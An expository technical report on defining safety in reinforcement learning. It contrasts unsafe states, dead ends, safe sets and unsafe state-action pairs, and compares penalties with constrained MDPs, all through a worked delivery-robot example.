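# Unsafe states and unsafe state-action pairs: defining safety for agents modelled as Markov decision processes

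## Markov decision processes and what makes a state Markov

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds the requirement that the agent avoid harm, in some applications even while it is still learning. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) gives the example of a robot that works among people and should never injure anyone while it explores. Researchers usually define such requirements precisely using a Markov decision process (MDP), a mathematical model in which an agent moves step by step from one state to another. Designers then mark certain states or state-action pairs as unsafe, as described in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*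 (Osogami, 2025).

A designer can mark either states or state-action pairs as unsafe, depending on whether the danger lies in where the agent is or in what it does there. A robot lying at the foot of a staircase is in a bad state whatever it does next. A robot standing at the top is in a safe state, though driving fast there may be unsafe. The choice affects what the designer has to know in advance and what a safety mechanism has to check at every step.

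### The parts of the model

Time in an MDP runs in steps. At step $t$ the agent receives a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. One step later it receives a reward $r_{t+1}$, which is a single number, and finds itself in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, whose textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is a standard introduction, build the model from these parts:

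- a set $S$ of states and a set $A$ of actions, both finite in the simplest case;
- the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$, that is, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ (for each $s$ and $a$ they add up to 1);
- the reward $r(s, a)$ that the agent can expect for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

Most versions add a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps away counts only $\gamma^k$ times as much as an immediate one.

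The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$: the probability that it takes action $a$ when it is in state $s$. Running a policy produces a trajectory, the sequence of states, actions and rewards from the start onwards. If $p_0$ gives the probabilities of the starting state, then the probability of a particular sequence $\tau$ of states and actions is a simple product, as Murphy (2024) sets out in *Reinforcement Learning*:

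$$p(\tau) = p_0(s_0) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The agent controls only the factors $\pi$, while the environment determines the factors $p$. The probability of an accident under a policy is the sum of these products over all trajectories that contain an accident.

A state can describe things other than an agent's location. Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, including a robot's own motors and battery. In one of their examples, the state of a robot that collects empty cans in an office is just its battery charge, high or low. Actions can range from motor voltages to a decision to go to graduate school. Their level of detail matters for safety because a coarse action hides the choices made in carrying it out. If the only available action is "cross the room", labelling it safe or unsafe cannot distinguish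 a careful crossing from a careless one.

### The Markov property

The word "Markov" stands for a condition on the state. Given the present state and action, the earlier past must add nothing to the prediction of what comes next. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) has the usual formula:

$$P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t) = P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t, s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, \ldots, s_0, a_0)$$

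Sutton and Barto prefer to see the Markov property as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". What happens next can depend on the past to any extent, provided that the state includes whatever part of the past still matters.

Suppose a ball rolls along a straight track at one metre per step and is now at the 5-metre mark. If it was at 4 a step ago, it will be at 6 next; if it was at 6, it will be at 4. Position alone is therefore not a Markov state, because predicting the next position also requires the previous one. If the state also includes velocity, it is Markov, because the position $x$ and velocity $v$ fully determine the next state: the position becomes $x + v$ and the velocity stays the same.

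If there is a window at the 7-metre mark, a ball at 6 metres is about to break it when rolling right but is harmless when rolling left. Someone who can label only positions has to call 6 metres either safe or unsafe, and will be wrong for one of the two directions.

Whether a description is Markov also depends on what the agent can do. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes a robot for which location is an adequate state when the actions are commands such as "go forward". If the actions are instead wheel accelerations, location is no longer enough to determine where the robot goes next, so the state must also include velocity.

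An agent that senses only positions can keep the last two and estimate the velocity from the difference. For a body that the agent pushes with a force, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats this as a partial solution that often works in practice. Including the velocity itself is an exact solution. Similarly, one screen of the Atari game Pong shows the ball's position but not its direction, so DQN, an early deep-learning agent for Atari games, took the last four screens as its input. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, looked through the 49 games on which DQN had been tested and found none in which four screens left out something that mattered. They then blanked each Pong screen with probability one half, so four screens were no longer enough and a player had to infer the ball's motion across the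 gaps.

The full record of everything the agent has observed and done is always a Markov state. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) calls this a purely theoretical construct, which seems right, because a full record never occurs twice in the same run and a designer could hardly go through all possible records and mark the unsafe ones. A useful state has to leave out most of the past, and choosing what to leave out takes skill.

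When a state is Markov, the best policy that looks only at the current state does as well as the best policy that looks at the whole past. The McGill University lecture *Markov Decision Processes. Dynamic Programming for policy evaluation* (2026) takes this result from Sutton and Barto. Likewise, the probability of an accident that the state records depends only on the present state and on what the agent does from now on, so it makes sense to label a state safe or unsafe.

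### A delivery robot

This report uses the following example throughout. A robot has to carry a parcel from a corridor across a landing to its goal. A ramp beside the landing is too steep for the robot to stop on. At each step, the robot can drive slowly or fast.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) |
|---|---|---|
| corridor | slow | landing (1) |
| corridor | fast | landing (0.9), ramp (0.1) |
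| landing | slow | goal (1) |
| landing | fast | goal (0.8), fallen (0.2) |
| ramp | slow or fast | fallen (1) |
| fallen | slow or fast | fallen (1) |
| goal | slow or fast | goal (1) |

Once the robot reaches "fallen" or "goal", it stays there. It makes at most two choices that matter, so there are only four possible plans in which it never chooses at random.

| In the corridor | On the landing | Reaches the goal | Falls |
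|---|---|---|---|
| slow | slow | 100% | 0% |
| fast | slow | 90% | 10% |
| slow | fast | 80% | 20% |
| fast | fast | 72% | 28% |

In the last row, for instance, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The remaining 0.28 is 0.1 for the ramp plus 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a fall on the landing.

These states are Markov because the table's transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Driving fast on the landing leads to a fall with probability 0.2, no matter how the robot got there. A real robot that raced down the corridor might arrive with momentum that affects its chance of falling. As with the ball, the state would then need to include speed, so the designer would have to split "landing" into "landing, moving slowly" and "landing, moving quickly".

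### Why reward alone seemed too little

An obvious way to keep the robot upright is to give it a negative reward for falling. This is in the spirit of what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. Their can-collecting robot, for example, earns 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it, so one breakdown cancels the reward from three cans.

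The right penalty for a fall is hard to choose. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 points at the goal, loses 3 for each slow step, and loses $C$ for a fall, with no discounting. If $C$ is below 5, the plan with the highest expected reward is to drive fast both times, and the robot falls in 28% of runs. If $C$ is between 5 and 23, the best plan is to drive fast in the corridor and slowly on the landing, and the robot falls in 10% of runs. The robot drives slowly throughout only if $C$ is above 23. If the corridor led to the ramp once in a thousand runs instead of once in ten, $C$ would have to exceed 2,993 to make the robot drive slowly throughout. A designer who doesn't know the transition probabilities, as is normal in reinforcement learning, cannot calculate these numbers.

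If the penalty is enormous, an agent that is still learning may stop trying things. *Constrained Exploration and Recovery from Experience Shaping* (Pham, De Magistris and colleagues, 2018) describes this dilemma for a robot that reaches for a target among obstacles. The robot can become reckless if collision penalties are low, but high penalties can discourage it from exploring. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) gives the same reason for preferring constraints to penalties.

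Penalties do have a theorem on their side. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) considers an agent whose actions have certain outcomes and which, on entering an unsafe state, stays there and loses $C$ at every step. Let rewards lie between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and let $H^*$ be the greatest number of steps that can pass before an unsafe action ends in a violation. Then the optimal policy always takes safe actions if

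$$C > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is about 0.11 when harm follows the mistake within 10 steps and about 151 when it can take 500. A sufficient penalty therefore exists, but the required size grows exponentially with the delay between the mistake and the harm, and the proof does not account for randomness.

The constrained MDP takes the price away and puts a limit in its place. Alongside the reward, the designer writes a cost function $c(s, a)$, a number for how far each state-action pair violates safety, and asks for the policy with the most reward among those whose expected total cost stays within a limit $d$:

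$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\Big] \le d$$

Ray and colleagues proposed making the constrained approach the standard formalism for safe exploration. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) call this approach prevalent in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, though the constraint comes in several forms.

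A limit can also require the agent to randomise, which a penalty cannot do. If the delivery robot may fall in at most 5% of runs and the points are as before, its best policy is to toss a coin in the corridor, drive fast on heads and slowly on tails, and always cross the landing slowly. No value of $C$ makes this the only optimal policy. Driving fast in the corridor is strictly better when $C$ is below 23, and driving slowly is strictly better when it is above 23. At exactly 23 the two are equally good, so an agent that maximises reward may drive fast every time and fall in 10% of runs. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) makes the general argument with a two-state model. Any single reward function has an optimal policy that never randomises, so if every solution of the constrained problem does randomise, maximising a merged reward is not guaranteed to find one.

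*ROSARL* (2023) argues against adding a separate cost function, because it can be as hard to design as a reward function and the effort would be better spent on improving the reward. This objection has some force when unsafe behaviour must never occur, since a large enough penalty can prevent it and a constraint mostly saves the designer from having to find the right penalty size. The objection has much less force when unsafe behaviour is allowed in at most 5% of runs, because a designer can write that limit into a constraint but not into a penalty.

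### What marking takes for granted

Someone must specify what counts as a violation before violations can be penalised or counted towards a limit. This specification works only if someone has defined the state, the agent observes it, and it contains everything relevant to safety. Osogami accepts that the approach is principled in theory, but objects that the Markov state is hard to define, represent or observe in open-ended settings.

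Defining the state means writing down the set $S$, which we need before we can mark states or state-action pairs as unsafe. Five words were enough for the delivery robot, but it is much less clear what the list would contain for a program that sends e-mails and runs commands on other people's computers.

Observation matters when the agent acts. Suppose the robot's camera returns the same grey picture on the landing and on the ramp. The table is still correct, including any mark on the ramp, but the robot cannot tell which row applies. This cannot happen in an MDP, which Murphy introduces as the special case of a partially observable MDP in which the agent sees the state.

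Requiring the state to contain everything relevant to safety is a stronger requirement than the Markov property, though the two are easy to confuse. A model with a single state called "world" satisfies the Markov formula, because the next state is always "world", but it is useless for telling safe from unsafe. In a more practical example, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, design a delivery vehicle that must not spend more than 20 time steps in zones that could damage its cargo. The vehicle's position and velocity may be enough to predict how it will move, but they don't include how many of the 20 steps it has already used. The rule in the McGill lecture is to count anything the agent should have remembered as part of the state, so the vehicle's state needs a counter of the steps spent in the zones.

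## Unsafe states: failures and the states that lead to them

Researchers use "unsafe state" to mean at least three different things, and a state can be unsafe in one sense and safe in another.

In the narrowest sense, an unsafe state is one that violates a safety requirement, such as a state in which a self-driving car has hit something. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) uses this definition. These states make up the failure set $F$, which the designer specifies. For the delivery robot, $F$ contains only "fallen".

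Failure can become unavoidable before it happens. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* describes a car moving so fast and so close to a pedestrian that it will hit them even if it brakes immediately. Many researchers call such a state a dead end. It is outside the failure set, but failure is certain whatever the agent does. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) applies the term to patients who will have a bad outcome whatever treatment they receive.

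A state has no safe action if it lies outside the failure set and every action in it carries some chance of eventual failure, however well the agent acts afterwards. This includes every dead end, but also states from which the agent might still avoid failure. For example, the robot's ramp is a dead end because it always leads to a fall. If the ramp were padded so that the robot fell half the time and otherwise rolled on to the goal, it would no longer be a dead end, but it would still have no safe action.

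| State | In the failure set | Outside it, with no safe action | Dead end |
|---|---|---|---|
| fallen | yes | no | no |
| ramp | no | yes | yes |
| padded ramp | no | yes | no |
| landing | no | no | no |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) classifies every state that is neither a failure nor a dead end as safe. The padded ramp would therefore count as safe, despite its 50% chance of a fall. This problem doesn't arise if every action has only one possible outcome, because failure is then either avoidable or inevitable. Much of the theory assumes this, which is probably why people often treat unsafe states and dead ends as the same thing.

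Planning researchers use "dead end" in another sense, for a state from which no policy can reach the goal, as in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (2024). A robot whose battery has died in the corridor is at a dead end in this sense, but it is safe because it will never fall.

### Computing the safe set

An agent that only avoids failure at the next step can reach a state from which failure is inevitable. A robot on the ramp, for example, has not fallen yet, but no action can stop it from falling. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and uses the viability kernel from control theory, which is the set of states from which an agent can avoid failure forever. In an MDP this is the safe set, the largest set of states outside $F$ in which each state has an action that always keeps the agent in the set. A largest set exists because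 the union of sets with this property also has it.

To find the safe set, start with every state outside $F$ and repeatedly remove any state in which no action stays inside with probability 1:

$$S_0 = S \setminus F, \qquad S_{k+1} = \Big\{ s \in S_k : \sum_{s' \in S_k} p(s' \mid s, a) = 1 \text{ for some action } a \Big\}$$

The procedure stops when a round removes nothing. For the delivery robot, $S_0$ contains the corridor, landing, ramp and goal. The first round removes the ramp, because both of its actions lead to "fallen". The corridor and landing stay because driving slowly keeps the robot in the set, and the goal stays too. Driving fast in the corridor can now take the robot out of the set, since it can lead to the ramp. Driving slowly still keeps the robot in the set, so the second round removes nothing, and the safe set is the corridor, landing and goal.

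Removing all the unsafe states can take many rounds. If the ramp were ten cells long and the robot rolled down one cell per step, each round would remove one cell, starting at the bottom, and the tenth would remove the top cell.

From any state in the final set, the agent can always choose an action that keeps it in the set, so it can avoid failure forever. From any state that was removed, every policy has some chance of failing. Every action in a state removed in the first round risks immediate failure, and every action in a state removed later risks a move to one removed earlier. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) proves a version of this result for agents that receive observations.

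*Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) gives an algorithm that computes the safe set in time proportional to the number of states times the number of actions. The algorithm requires only the possible transitions, not their probabilities. This helps when the designer doesn't know the probabilities, but it also makes the safe set very strict. If the robot's slow gear breaks and it can only drive fast, the first round removes the ramp and the landing, the second removes the corridor, and only the goal is left. The safe set then gives the robot no reason to prefer the landing, where it has an 80% chance of success, to the ramp, where it has none.

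### The lowest achievable probability of failure

A graded measure makes that distinction. Let $f(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from state $s$. It satisfies

$$f(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \in F \\ \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, f(s') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With the slow gear broken, $f$ is 0 at the goal, 0.2 on the landing and 1 on the ramp. In the corridor it is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. With the gear repaired, $f$ is 0 everywhere except on the ramp and in "fallen".

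At the goal the equation becomes $f(\text{goal}) = f(\text{goal})$, which any number satisfies. The right answer is the smallest solution. A computer can find it by starting from 0 everywhere outside $F$ and applying the equation repeatedly. The values rise towards the answer, so stopping early makes a state look safer than it is. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) describes a remedy that first simplifies the MDP so that the equation has only one solution, then also works downwards from an upper bound. The true probability lies between the two results.

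A designer who accepts some risk can choose a tolerance $\alpha$ and mark the states where $f(s) \le \alpha$, as in *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020). These are exactly the states from which the agent can avoid failure with probability at least $1 - \alpha$. The agent may start in any marked state, but it might later move to an unmarked one. For example, with the broken gear and a tolerance of 0.3, the corridor is marked, but the robot's next step from there has a one in ten chance of taking it to the ramp, which is unmarked.

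The agent does not need a separate policy for each tolerance. *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games* (2024) proves that, with finitely many actions, a single policy that depends only on the current state achieves the lowest failure probability from every state. *RECREG* (2026) likewise proves that one policy attains the largest safe set at every risk level. With infinitely many actions, a policy may need memory. Suppose the $i$-th action in a state fails with probability $2^{-i}$ and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. A policy without memory runs the same risk at every step, so it eventually fails with probability 1. An agent with memory can start with the eleventh action and take the next one at each step, which keeps its total risk below 0.1%.

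Even the graded measure can become useless for robots in noisy surroundings. *EigenSafe* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2025) points out that the probability of staying safe forever is typically zero in every state, unless some policy can avoid failure almost surely. For example, a robot with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step survives 1,000 steps with probability 37% and 10,000 steps with probability 0.005%. The paper therefore fixes a policy and measures how quickly its chance of survival shrinks. Starting from state $s$, the probability of avoiding failure for $t$ steps is roughly $c\,\phi(s)\,\lambda^t$ when $t$ is large. A larger $\lambda$ means that the policy is safer overall, and a larger $\phi(s)$ means that $s$ is a safer state to start from under that policy. Because both values depend on the chosen policy, a state may have a low $\phi(s)$ only because that policy handles it badly.

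### From a list of failures to a way of avoiding them

One might object that a list of failures doesn't show how to avoid them. One can know that "fallen" is bad without knowing that the ramp is bad too.

Together with the transition probabilities, however, the list of failures determines both the safe set and $f$. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that, for deterministic systems, the dynamics and the violations the designer specifies uniquely determine which states are safe and which are irrecoverable. The designer only has to recognise a failure, such as a fall. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* deliberately does not identify which states are recoverable, because doing so would require knowing the dynamics.

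An agent that learns without a model of its environment's dynamics typically has to fail before it can learn what leads to failure. The algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* instead learns a model and uses it to predict ten steps ahead. On four simulated robots, it earned rewards comparable to those of several model-free methods, with far fewer safety violations. It still failed sometimes, and it begins by collecting data with a random policy. Its safety theorem assumes that the model's set of predictions always includes the true next state.

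Another approach requires only one policy known to be cautious. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024) call a state recoverable if a simulation shows that a fixed backup policy, such as full braking, reaches a safe stop within a set number of steps. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can use this test while the agent runs. The test is cautious because it tries only one policy. For example, a car that is too close to an obstacle to stop but could still steer around it is in the safe set. If the backup policy only brakes, the test would not classify the car's state as recoverable.

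### How large a penalty must be

Many agents learn from penalties instead of computing a safe set. When actions have deterministic outcomes, a large enough penalty makes the optimal policy safe. Massiani and colleagues also prove that if failure always follows within some fixed time of leaving the safe set, then above a certain penalty the optimal policy is the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory, because an agent that stays in the safe set never incurs it. This holds only when the designer tolerates no risk.

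The penalty has to grow exponentially with the delay before failure because it comes so long after the mistake. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) instead penalises the agent as soon as it enters an irreversible state, giving it slightly less than the worst ordinary reward at every step from then on. Even a tiny difference makes the mistake worse than any course that avoids irreversible states, however long the delay before the harm. This works only if the agent can recognise irreversible states, and a list of failures does not provide that knowledge.

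When outcomes are random, the penalty also has to outweigh the temptation of small risks. *ROSARL* considers tasks that always end, either safely or in failure, and derives the penalty

$$(R_{\max} - R_{\min}) \, \frac{D}{\kappa}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest ordinary rewards. $D$ is the largest expected number of steps to the end of a run, over all starting states and policies. To get $\kappa$, compare each pair of policies in the state where their chances of a safe ending differ most, then take the smallest of these differences. Roughly, a riskier policy can gain at most $(R_{\max} - R_{\min})D$ in reward and raises the chance of failure by at least $\kappa$, so a penalty above the ratio makes the risk a bad bargain.

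For the delivery robot, rewards range from −3 to 10 and every run from the corridor takes two steps. The smallest difference in the probability of falling is 0.08, between the plans that fall in 20% and 28% of runs (ignoring the choice on the ramp, which changes nothing). The formula gives 13 × 2 / 0.08 = 325, but for this robot any penalty above 23 is enough. *ROSARL* presents the formula's value as an exact threshold, below which optimal policies are unsafe. But the value can be far higher than a particular reward function requires, as it is here, so it is better to treat it as a sufficient penalty.

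*ROSARL* finds that larger penalties lengthen training in a grid world where the agent must avoid lava and a random action replaces the agent's chosen action a quarter of the time.

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (2012) shows by example that no single penalty works for every problem. Suppose a dead end has penalty $P$, and a state has only one action, which costs $\varepsilon(P+1)$, reaches the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise leads to the dead end. The expected cost of the action is $\varepsilon(P+1) + (1-\varepsilon)P = P + \varepsilon$, so an agent that minimises cost would prefer a certain dead end to a small chance of reaching the goal. Raising $P$ doesn't help, because the cost of the action rises with it. If the action had a fixed cost $c$, the agent would prefer it for any $P$ above $c/\varepsilon$.

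### Giving an agent its distance from danger

Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, studied how penalties can make a learner timid. They used Island Navigation, a grid game in which an agent has to reach a goal without entering water. Entering water brings a penalty and ends the episode, and only reaching the goal earns a reward. They made four versions with different starts, goals and water cells, and picked one at random for each episode so that the agent could not memorise a single route. They cut episodes off after 100 steps.

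Every agent saw an image of the whole grid. Some also received the distance to the nearest water cell, counted in horizontal and vertical steps. A DQN agent given this distance learned to assign low values to states at distance 1 and high values to states at distance 3, and it converged to an optimal policy. A DQN agent without it assigned low values to all states and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, so it avoided the water but often didn't reach the goal.

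The image contained everything needed to work out the distance, so the agent without the number had the information but lacked a useful representation of it. The result comes from four small grids, but it suggests that a penalty alone can be a poor way to teach an agent which states are dangerous.

A state's distance from failure does not determine whether it is in the safe set. Moves in this game are deterministic, so a cell at the water's edge is in the safe set as long as the agent can keep moving between land cells. Such a cell is still risky for a learner that sometimes moves at random. The top cell of the ten-cell ramp looks safe because it is ten steps from a fall, but it is outside the safe set because the fall is certain. Mani and colleagues acknowledge this weakness for long one-way tracks, but consider such cases untypical of most robots.

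For harder tasks, they trained a network to predict the number of steps to the next violation from the agent's own experience. They added its predictions to the inputs of several existing algorithms, including CPO, a standard method for constrained MDPs. These are the averages for CPO over five training runs:

| Task and measure | CPO | CPO with predicted distance |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen in a robot hand: drops during training | 6,667 | 4,797 |
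| Turning a pen in a robot hand: final return | 4,154 | 7,176 |
| Driving in traffic: total collision cost during training | 2,715 | 1,997 |
| Driving in traffic: final success rate | 9% | 47% |

The gains are large, though the driving success rate varied widely between runs. The agent still dropped the pen 4,797 times while learning, so it is unsuitable for training on anything breakable.

### Asking whether the agent can return

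In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define safety by whether the agent can get back to where it started, rather than by a list of failures. A learner flying a model helicopter, for example, should be able to land it whenever someone ends the experiment.

Let $\beta$ be the agent's probabilities over the possible dynamics $P$ of its environment, and let $T$ be a random time at which someone recalls it. An exploration policy $\pi_o$ is $\delta$-safe if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ with

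$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \beta}\Big[ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[ \Pr(\pi_r \text{ reaches home from } s_T) \big] \Big] \ge \delta$$

With $\delta = 0.9$, the agent must have at least a 90% chance of getting home after the recall. The definition labels whole policies rather than states, and Moldovan and Abbeel defend this choice with an example. Two policies take the same first action and pass through the same state. One is safe at level 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action that has a one-in-ten chance of leading to an inescapable state, so it is certain to end up there. Neither the first action nor the shared state can be labelled "safe" or "unsafe", because the danger depends on how often the agent takes the risky action. This argument assumes that the designer tolerates some risk. If the designer tolerates none and knows the dynamics, the risky action is unacceptable even once, and labelling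 states and actions is enough.

Checking returnability is easy when the dynamics are known, because the highest probability of return satisfies an equation like the one for $f$, with a maximum in place of the minimum. When the dynamics are uncertain, checking it is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The proof uses one of these problems, 3SAT, which asks whether each variable in a set can be assigned true or false so that every clause in a list holds. A clause holds when at least one of its three alternatives does.

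Moldovan and Abbeel turn the clauses into a series of barriers between the agent and its home. Each barrier has three gates, one per alternative, and a gate opens only if its alternative is true. The agent considers every assignment equally likely. It leaves home by an open route, stops on the far side of the barriers and must then return through them. It has some chance of getting home exactly when at least one assignment satisfies every clause. A method that could always tell whether this trip is safe could therefore solve 3SAT. With $m$ variables the chance of return may be as small as $2^{-m}$, so the difficulty is in distinguishing a very small chance of return from zero.

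A tempting shortcut is to average over the possible dynamics. Suppose the only way home is through a door that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. The true chance of return is 0.5. In the averaged model the door opens on half of all attempts, so a robot that keeps pushing always gets home, and the shortcut gives a probability of 1. Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model but subtract a correction wherever the dynamics are uncertain:

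$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_\beta\Big[\min\big(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - \mathbb{E}_\beta[P(s' \mid s,a)]\big)\Big]$$

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the corrected value never exceeds the true probability of return. For the door, the correction is −0.5 per push, so the value $v$ solves $v = -0.5 + 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5v$, which gives 0. This is safe but pessimistic. Half the correction would give exactly 0.5, and in their grid-world experiments they also found the correction twice as large as necessary. The computation then has two manageable steps. The first finds the best return policy in the corrected model, and the second solves a constrained MDP for the best exploration policy that preserves enough chance of return.

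They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily enter a crater it could not leave. They measured how much its uncertainty about the terrain (the entropy of its height map) fell over 15,000 steps.

| Required chance of return | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
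| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| none | 3,214 |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without the correction did as badly, even with a required chance of 0.98. The safety constraint therefore helped exploration here, but it made planning slower. Each step took about 6 seconds to plan at level 0.98, compared with 1.6 seconds without the constraint.

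Returnability suits exploration better than jobs with a permanent result. The delivery robot never leaves its goal, so the criterion would count a successful delivery as a failure to return. The criterion also misses damage that the state does not record, so a robot could break a vase, drive home and still pass. Impact measures, which penalise side effects, are meant to close this gap.

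## Unsafe state-action pairs: judging an action where it is taken

The delivery robot's corridor is in the safe set, but driving fast there can take the robot to the ramp. Marking only the ramp as unsafe does not specify which actions to avoid in the corridor. A designer can instead mark driving fast in the corridor as an unsafe state-action pair, which is an action that is unsafe in a particular state.

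Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, define these pairs by their consequences. Each transition comes with a damage signal, which is 1 if the transition causes harm and 0 otherwise. A pair is unsafe if

- the action can cause damage at once, or
- it can lead to a state in which every action is unsafe.

"Can" means with any probability above zero. The definition refers to itself but is not circular, because one can find the unsafe pairs in rounds, as with the safe set, starting with those that can cause damage immediately. Equivalently, a pair is unsafe if some risk of damage remains however well the agent acts afterwards.

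For the robot, let the damage signal be 1 whenever the next state is "fallen".

| State and action | Can cause a fall at once | Unsafe by its consequences |
|---|---|---|
| corridor, slow | no | no |
| corridor, fast | no | yes |
| landing, slow | no | no |
| landing, fast | yes | yes |
| ramp, slow or fast | yes | yes |

*SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) uses the middle column as its definition, marking a pair as unsafe if the next state may be unsafe. The reason given is that engineers can often list forbidden pairs without knowing the transition probabilities. But this one-step label misses driving fast in the corridor, because the harm comes a step later. The paper also requires a safe policy to choose an unmarked action in any state where some action is marked. The ramp has no unmarked action, so the robot has no safe policy. The one-step label agrees with the consequence-based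 definition when every state outside the failure set has an action that cannot cause failure at the next step.

### Why learning agents use pairs

A robot in the corridor can use the fact that the ramp is unsafe only if it knows which actions can lead there. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain that they learn values for state-action pairs because a value for each state cannot rank the available actions unless the agent also knows the dynamics. With labels on pairs, the robot only has to compare the labels for "corridor, slow" and "corridor, fast".

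*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) describes both options for a four-legged robot. One combines a safety score for states with a model that predicts the next state. The other scores states and actions together and needs no such model, but it still needs information about where actions lead, which it gets from the training data.

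The labels can also come from people. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, consider a cleaning robot whose owner can say whether an action in a given situation is safe, but would struggle to give it a numerical score. The robot starts with a set of candidate rules for telling safe pairs from unsafe ones, and with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. It then repeats these steps:

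1. Among the policies that every remaining candidate rule considers safe, find one that is likely to reach states where the candidates disagree about some action.
2. Run that policy and record the states it visits.
3. Between runs, ask the owner about the disputed actions in those states, and discard every candidate that contradicts an answer.

At the end, the robot looks for the policy with the most reward among those that all the remaining candidate rules classify as safe. Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action, even during training, and that the number of questions stays manageable. This depends on the correct rule being among the candidates from the start, and on what the owner means by "safe". An owner who thinks only one step ahead would approve of driving fast in the corridor, and the robot would learn that mistake.

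### Risk depends on what the agent does next

If some risk is acceptable, a yes-or-no label is too coarse and each pair needs a probability of failure. Let $q^\pi(s,a)$ be the probability of ever suffering damage if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, prove that when a run ends at the first damage,

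$$q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[D_{t+1} + q^\pi(S_{t+1}, A_{t+1}) \,\big|\, S_t = s, A_t = a\big]$$

where $D_{t+1}$ is the damage signal. In words, the risk of an action is the chance of damage on the next transition plus the average risk that remains afterwards.

The policy $\pi$ makes a large difference, as the risks of the delivery robot's four plans show:

| Action in the corridor | Risk if careful afterwards | Risk if always fast afterwards |
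|---|---|---|
| slow | 0 | 0.20 |
| fast | 0.10 | 0.28 |

A slow start followed by a fast landing is therefore riskier than a fast start followed by a slow landing. Driving fast in the corridor has no single risk value, because the risk depends on how the agent behaves later.

A designer who tolerates no risk can assume the best possible behaviour after an action, as in the consequence-based definition. The action is unacceptable if even the best continuation leaves some risk. Otherwise, it is acceptable as long as the agent keeps choosing safe actions.

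Other methods judge an action by what the agent will probably do afterwards. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) estimates the probability that the agent will later fail if it follows its own policy as restricted by safety constraints. The estimate therefore excludes reckless later actions that the constraints would block.

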